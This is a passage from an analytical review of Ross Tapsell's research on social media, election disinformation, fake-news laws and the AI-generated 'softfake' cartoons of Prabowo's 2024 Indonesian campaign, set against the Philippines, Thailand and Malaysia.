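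Onno Purbo, a digital activist, argues in his chapter that cheaper connections would not close the whole gap, because people also need skills, material in their own languages and a reason to go online. Usman Hamid, a human rights lawyer, describes the legal risks people face online. Prosecutions under the 2008 law on electronic information rose from two in 2009 to 41 in 2014, and state officials made more than a third of the complaints.

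The chapters on commerce extend Tapsell's argument beyond the news. Bede Moore, who helped found Indonesia's e-commerce industry, describes how large conglomerates came to dominate it. Michele Ford and Vivian Honan find that drivers for the motorcycle taxi company Go-Jek gained better pay and conditions than traditional drivers but could not set their own fares. Because the drivers shared something like an employer, they could also organise and bargain with it.

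In a review that ISEAS quotes on its page for the book, Andrew Sheng calls it a book of "great hope and serious warnings". He also says that any book on digital technology more than two years old will be obsolete when it reaches its readers. The user figures are obsolete, but the chapters on who owns the companies and who gets prosecuted have aged better.

### From hope to worry

Tapsell's next edited book, with the political scientist Aim Sinpeng, covers eight Southeast Asian countries. Its publication date varies by edition. ISEAS dates the book to 2020 in its catalogue and an e-book chapter to 21 October 2020. The Singapore edition's title page gives 2021, and UBC Press's Canadian listing gives 2022.

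Sinpeng and Tapsell begin the introduction to *From Grassroots Activism to Disinformation* (2021) with a successful campaign in Vietnam. In 2015 the authorities in Hanoi planned to cut down some 6,700 trees. A Facebook page opposing the plan quickly gathered more than 55,000 likes, people protested in the streets, and Vietnam's one-party government stopped the felling within days. In Thailand, an online petition with more than 500,000 signatures helped defeat a plan to route all internet traffic through a single gateway.

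The editors then ask "what went wrong?" and argue that activists had room to organise because governments had mostly left the internet alone. When rulers saw that it could threaten them, they began to use it to manipulate opinion and watch their opponents. The editors asked each author to identify a turning point, and most chose an election. For Cambodia it was the 2013 election, when the ruling party nearly lost power and began to take social media seriously. For Thailand it was instead the military coups of 2006 and 2014.

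Some chapters don't fit this sequence well. Dien Luong finds that Vietnam's Communist Party tried to control online information from early on, without much success, and that activism there continues. The Indonesian chapter fits even less well. The editors cite Jokowi's 2014 victory as an example of social media's early promise, but Muninggar Sri Saraswati traces the country's "buzzers", people paid to push political messages or attack critics online, to his 2012 campaign with Ahok. Tapsell had used that campaign to show what young internet users could do. If Saraswati is right, volunteering and paid manipulation developed together in Indonesia, so a sequence of hope followed by corruption is too simple.

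In a 2021 review, Ia Marañon argues that opponents of Duterte who tried to counter disinformation by promoting critical thinking had overlooked the industry behind social media. Sinpeng and Tapsell likewise doubt that better algorithms will be enough, because the people who produce disinformation keep finding ways around them. They are also wary of "fake news" laws, which can frighten people into private groups. They want reformists to "reclaim" social media, though their introduction is clearer about the need for this than about how to do it.

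Private groups also create a problem for researchers, which Tapsell discusses in a 17-page ISEAS study, *Deepening the Understanding of Social Media's Impact in Southeast Asia* (2020). He argues that the region's internet users are far more diverse than most reports suggest. They include young people in cities with laptops and fast Wi-Fi, and older people in rural areas who use cheap phones for Facebook and WhatsApp. He finds that Southeast Asians generally trust social media more than people in Western countries do, which he attributes to distrust of local mainstream media and official sources. He also calls for clearer, properly enforced rules on how platforms and apps use personal data and sell it to advertisers, including politicians.

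Researchers have often relied on Twitter because its data is easy to collect. But Sinpeng and Tapsell cite a study showing that only 25 per cent of people in Malaysia got news there, compared with 64 per cent from Facebook and 54 per cent from WhatsApp. Tapsell expects more conversation to move into closed groups, where large-scale data analysis will be less useful. He thinks ethnographers, who join communities and study them from the inside, will learn more.

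For a chapter in *Digital Indonesia*, Nava Nuraniyah studied private chat groups of Islamist extremists and found that the women's group talked mostly about everyday personal matters, which public posts would not have revealed. But a researcher inside a few groups can't tell how typical they are, so ethnography is better at explaining why people believe a message than at measuring how far it has spread.

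## What has he found about disinformation and AI in election campaigns?

Tapsell studies elections with the close-up methods he recommends to other researchers, interviewing campaign workers and watching what they do.

In *Mitigating Disinformation in Southeast Asian Elections*, written for a NATO research centre in Riga, Ong and Tapsell (2020) compared the 2019 elections in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. Jonathan Corpus Ong, who studies digital media at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, did the research in Thailand. Tapsell worked in Indonesia from January to April 2019, and they studied the Philippines with Nicole Curato. They interviewed politicians, strategists and journalists, and observed online communities over long periods. They found no evidence that anyone abroad was producing material to sway these elections, although Filipino strategists admitted that Chinese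 business tycoons had funded some mayoral candidates. The manipulation was domestic, and a wider range of politicians was paying for it than before.

### The disinformation trade

In Indonesia, candidates distanced themselves from the dirtiest campaigning and left political operators to pay for it. Teams of buzzers pushed hashtags declaring Jokowi or Prabowo the winner of a televised debate before it had started. Campaigners said they often tested a smear on Twitter and, if it spread, made more material for YouTube and WhatsApp. News sites sometimes reported these smears as a "black campaign", which spread them further. Both sides took part. *'When They Go Low, We Go Lower'*, Tapsell's New York Times article from the week of the vote, described record levels of negative campaigning. The title comes from a Jokowi campaigner who thought Michelle Obama's advice to "go high" had failed because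 Trump won.

According to a study from ISEAS, buzzers also present themselves as citizen journalists who enlighten misinformed audiences and reveal what happens behind the scenes in politics. They may therefore not think of themselves as propagandists.

In the Philippines, the chief strategists were respected advertising and public relations executives who also managed corporate brands. By 2019 they had switched from celebrities with millions of followers to influencers with fewer than 100,000, who seemed more authentic and attracted less attention from moderators. Some were fitness models who posted political messages between shirtless selfies, then deleted the messages after the campaign to avoid the rules on disclosing spending. Disinformation in Thailand relied more on the military and partisan television. Nation TV broadcast a faked phone call between an opposition leader, Thanathorn,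 and the exiled former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra. Internet users quickly exposed it, but the channel did not apologise and the election commission did nothing.

Ong and Tapsell sorted these arrangements into "work models" according to who employs the workers and why. A politician's own staff may run fake accounts as an extra duty, while a clickbait company publishes political falsehoods for the advertising income. In *Demystifying disinformation shadow economies* (2022), they returned to Indonesia and the Philippines and examined four such models, hoping that knowledge of how the campaigns are organised would help to prevent them. Cutting off advertising income could ruin a clickbait company, but it would not stop a mayor's assistant whose boss has told her to run fake accounts.

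Tapsell thinks the disinformation trade has become permanent. The Strategist's *Southeast Asia on the forefront of disinformation for profit and power* reports his view that it grew from activity such as Malaysian parties' use of "cybertroopers" in the 2013 election.

### Incumbents and "fake news" laws

Incumbents did well in all three countries in 2019. Ong and Tapsell attribute this partly to the incumbents' use of the state's information machinery and to regulators who were quicker to punish the opposition. They did not think social media decided the results. Local organisers still mattered, especially among rural and working-class voters, although stories that began online could shape mainstream news.

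Thailand is a weak example of an incumbent winning through information. The opposition party Pheu Thai won the most seats, and the military's allies kept power after two official decisions that would have mattered whatever people posted online. The authorities banned another opposition party during the campaign, and the election commission changed how it allocated some seats once the results were in.

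In Indonesia, false rumours that Jokowi was Chinese and had a Christian parent had circulated since 2014. Among respondents to a national survey who had heard each claim, nearly a quarter believed that he was Chinese and about a fifth believed that he had a Christian parent. He still won the 2019 election with about 55 per cent of the vote. The researchers say a false report of an attack on a mosque played a part in the riots that followed, but that its precise effect is unclear.

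Ong and Tapsell were at least as worried about the official response as about the disinformation itself. Indonesian police arrested people who spread false material about Jokowi during the campaign, but nobody who slandered his opponents. In Thailand, the authorities used a computer crime law, with penalties of up to five years in prison, against opposition politicians. Ong and Tapsell warn that such measures may do more harm than disinformation, especially when the politicians who write the laws also pay for disinformation.

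In his 2024 interview with Qureshi, Tapsell said these laws are popular anyway because people no longer trust the platforms and feel that somebody has to act. They also believe what they share is true, so they don't expect the police to come for them. He cited Malaysia's 2018 law, which defined fake news as "news which is false or fake" and so left the term's meaning to whoever enforced the law.

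### Video and gender in Malaysia

Malaysia had revoked that law by its November 2022 general election, which Tapsell considers the freest in the country's history. He spent two weeks on the campaign trail with candidates from all parties and described the trip in *How Video Campaigning Shaped Malaysia's Election* (2022), a commentary for RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Many candidates had at least five social media staff, one or two of whom followed them everywhere to livestream speeches and record short, choreographed clips.

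Tapsell thinks the most important clips were the damaging ones, not the inspiring videos campaigners wanted to make. Zahid Hamidi, leader of the party UMNO, told a party congress that his coalition had to win to prevent selective prosecutions. To many viewers, it sounded as if he had wanted the election to avoid his own prosecution for corruption. A later clip showed the former prime minister Muhyiddin Yassin warning of "Jews" and "Christianisation". Muhyiddin said opponents had edited it selectively. Zahid's clip hurt him without being fabricated, so it is hard to fit into a debate about fake news.

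Tapsell says Zahid's coalition declined in the polls from the time of the speech, but concedes that the effect of the videos may be impossible to measure. In *Social Media and Malaysia's 2022 Election*, Tapsell (2023) argues more confidently that professional social media campaigning can lead to disinformation and ultimately polarisation. The two weeks of fieldwork support the claim about professional campaigning better than the one about polarisation, which would require evidence of how voters' attitudes changed. He resists the popular explanation that TikTok was to blame, since video was growing on every major platform, phones and connections had improved, and parties were spending more.

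Tapsell has also studied how online abuse affects women in politics. The Australian National University lists *Gendered Disinformation and Election Campaigning*, his 2024 article with J. Chandrarao about Malaysia. He told Qureshi that his work with the Malaysian group KRYSS Network had found many women who felt they could not win an election because of such attacks. This is evidence of what the women expected, but it doesn't show that the attacks reduced their vote. A study of votes alone, though, would miss the harm to any women who decided not to stand because of the attacks.

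### "A fake campaign without fake news"

Prabowo campaigned in 2019 as an angry outsider, "fed up" with an evil elite in Jakarta, but in 2024 he ran as a *gemoy* (cute) grandfather. *The great rebrand*, Tapsell's main account of the 2024 election, describes the AI-generated cartoon avatars that the campaign put on posters and huge screens, and a dance that became Prabowo's trademark. Prabowo, a former general accused of human rights abuses, now told crowds that Indonesians must unite and stop slandering one another. A campaign official called the new style "an oasis" for voters tired of attacks.

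Fact-checkers had prepared for deepfakes, AI-made video or audio of people saying or doing things they never did. But the cartoons were obviously artificial and made no false claim that anyone could check. In an article published soon after the vote, Tapsell argued that AI had served "to sanitize discourse rather than muddy it", according to the newsletter of CIGI (2024), the Canadian think tank that published the article. He also called the campaign "a fake campaign without fake news", a phrase that HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Redefining the Concept of Misinformation* (2025) uses to show how poorly the usual distinction between misinformation and disinformation fits political propaganda.

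Tapsell uses the term "softfakes" for AI-made images or videos that make a candidate likeable, often without hiding that they are artificial. He takes the term from Rumman Chowdhury, then the US science envoy for AI, who urged voters to resist finding softfakes funny or cute. Tapsell calls the wider strategy "toxic positivity", which treats constant cheerfulness as normal and rejects criticism in the name of unity and harmony.

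Cheerful campaigns are common, but Tapsell applies the second term only to those that also avoid scrutiny. Prabowo stayed away from Indonesian journalists who might question him about his past, and was the only candidate who did not answer a Human Rights Watch questionnaire. He attended the televised debates but offered little policy, praised his opponents and danced when the discussion became heated. Little of this required AI, and Tapsell doesn't try to separate the effect of the cartoons from that of the dancing, the paid influencers or the refused interviews.

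The cheerful tone also made criticism look like dirty campaigning. The Indonesian anti-hoax organisation MAFINDO could not easily object to Prabowo, because he promised the "positive" society and stronger national stability that were its own stated mission. In the last days before the vote, activists and scholars released *Dirty Vote*, a documentary about fraudulent election practices. Prabowo's team called it slander. Indonesians were used to last-minute smears, so anyone unwilling to watch two hours of detailed argument could easily dismiss it as another one.

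Tapsell sees the same strategy in Ferdinand Marcos Jr's 2022 victory in the Philippines, and features of it in both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's 2024 campaigns. The American examples stretch the term, which may not distinguish much if it fits both campaigns. The Philippine comparison is closer, but Melbourne Asia Review, which also compares the two rebrandings, notes that Marcos benefited from coordinated disinformation about the source of his family's wealth. His campaign therefore combined cheerfulness with falsehoods that a fact-checker could have challenged.

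### Did TikTok elect Prabowo?

Tapsell cites surveys from a month before the election but does not name the pollster. About 60 per cent of Indonesians had heard of the gemoy campaign, and over 70 per cent of those liked it, or a little over two-fifths of the public. Over 57 per cent of weekly TikTok users and 61.6 per cent of daily users said they were likely to vote for Prabowo. The share leaning towards him was probably lower among television viewers (48 per cent) and daily X users (40 per cent), but Tapsell's wording could also mean that these were the shares of Prabowo's supporters who used each medium.

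The figures show that TikTok use was associated with support for Prabowo, but not that one caused the other. People who already liked him may have spent more time on the app enjoying the dances. How far TikTok users differed from the public also depends on his overall support. Sastramidjaja and Alauddin report in *Strategies of seduction on social media* that pollsters put him at around 40 per cent before the official campaign began and over 50 per cent by February. If he stood near 50 per cent in January, weekly TikTok users were about seven points more favourable to him than the public, and daily users about twelve.

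Age may explain some of that gap, since younger people were especially drawn to TikTok. But Fulcrum's *How TikTok's Visual Politics Shaped Indonesia's 2024 Election* reports that people between 18 and 40 made up over half of TikTok's users, and voters under 40 also made up over half of the electorate. So age may explain less than it seems to, unless daily users were much younger than the rest. To find out, a pollster would have to compare users and non-users of the same age.

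Tapsell thinks the most important factor was Jokowi, whose popularity stood at around 80 per cent. Prabowo's support grew sharply after Jokowi's son Gibran became his running mate. Jokowi's backing also gave the campaign access to the influencers and buzzers who had promoted his government for years, and Prabowo added his own money. By one estimate Tapsell cites, Prabowo spent up to 30 times as much as his rivals. Jokowi's support and the online campaign therefore worked together, so a survey of media habits can't separate their effects.

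### Rules for AI, or a different internet?

Jalli and Wihardja drew a different lesson from the same election. In *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the ISEAS institute's site Fulcrum, they argue that AI can undermine the integrity of future elections. They want countries to regulate AI-generated political content across the information supply chain and to develop strategies against disinformation and manipulation.

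Such rules could help against a convincing deepfake, a danger Tapsell does not rule out in his account of 2024. They would do less about a campaign like Prabowo's. Voters could already see that AI had made a cartoon, so a label would give them no new information, and no rule about AI content would have made him give interviews. Enforcement is also a problem, given how Indonesian police used the existing law in 2019. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Can Indonesia Fight Disinformation Without Oppression?* argues that regulation is unlikely to work there without more transparent platforms and better public education.

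Tapsell wants researchers and fact-checkers to pay less attention to whether a message is true or fake, and more to who made it, whom it serves and how people come to accept it as knowledge. These questions suit the gemoy campaign, but they are getting harder to answer. By 2024 he had trouble finding out even the names of the companies involved, whereas fifteen years earlier he could sit in a campaign's social media "war room" and watch poorly paid volunteers post. He does not say what disclosure rules would fix this.

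Moving too far from questions of truth also carries a risk. Amnesty International (2026) reports that Indonesian authorities, including the military, have used online disinformation under President Prabowo to portray critics as "foreign agents", and that intimidation and violent attacks have followed. This supports Tapsell's warning that the cuddly image was misleading. It also shows that the older kind of disinformation, false accusations that need refuting, continued after the cheerful campaign of 2024.

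His most ambitious proposal is for a less corporate internet that serves as a public good, perhaps built by a younger generation. He says this means more than breaking up monopolies. He told Qureshi that Facebook still did something about disinformation, though not enough, while X had largely stopped trying. Holding such companies to account would still leave them in control of public debate, so he wants to move beyond "tech platform accountability", a phrase close to the title of his own infodemic grant.

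He doesn't explain who would own this public internet, pay for it or decide what to remove from it. A government is the obvious source of public money, but he has found that governments in the region are major producers of disinformation and enforce speech laws selectively. A public internet would need strong protection from the state, and he hasn't described how that would work.

### Too much information

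His recent work focuses more on the volume of material online. *Is Indonesia in the midst of an 'infodemic'?* (Tapsell 2024), a conference paper based on fieldwork during that year's election, describes an over-abundance of pseudo-news sites, paid influencers and buzzers while independent media companies were laying off journalists. He leaves open whether this variety online makes disinformation more harmful or helps to counter it. In April 2025 he published a peer-reviewed article on the subject, *Social Media and Information Abundance*, in the journal *Indonesia*.

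The smears of 2019 and the cartoons of 2024 can both be seen as part of information abundance, since both can crowd out reporting about a candidate's record. Abundance also makes fact-checking harder, because each correction has to compete for attention with everything else.

Tapsell has continued to study fact-checkers. Tapsell and Zainul's *Malaysia* (August 2025) is a chapter on new fact-checking initiatives in that country. The book it appears in also examines how such groups across East and Southeast Asia fund their work and cope with political pressure and threats to their safety. Funding was already a concern in his study with Ong. They warned that fact-checkers who took government money could look partisan, while those who worked for Facebook could not fact-check politicians' own statements under the company's rules at the time.
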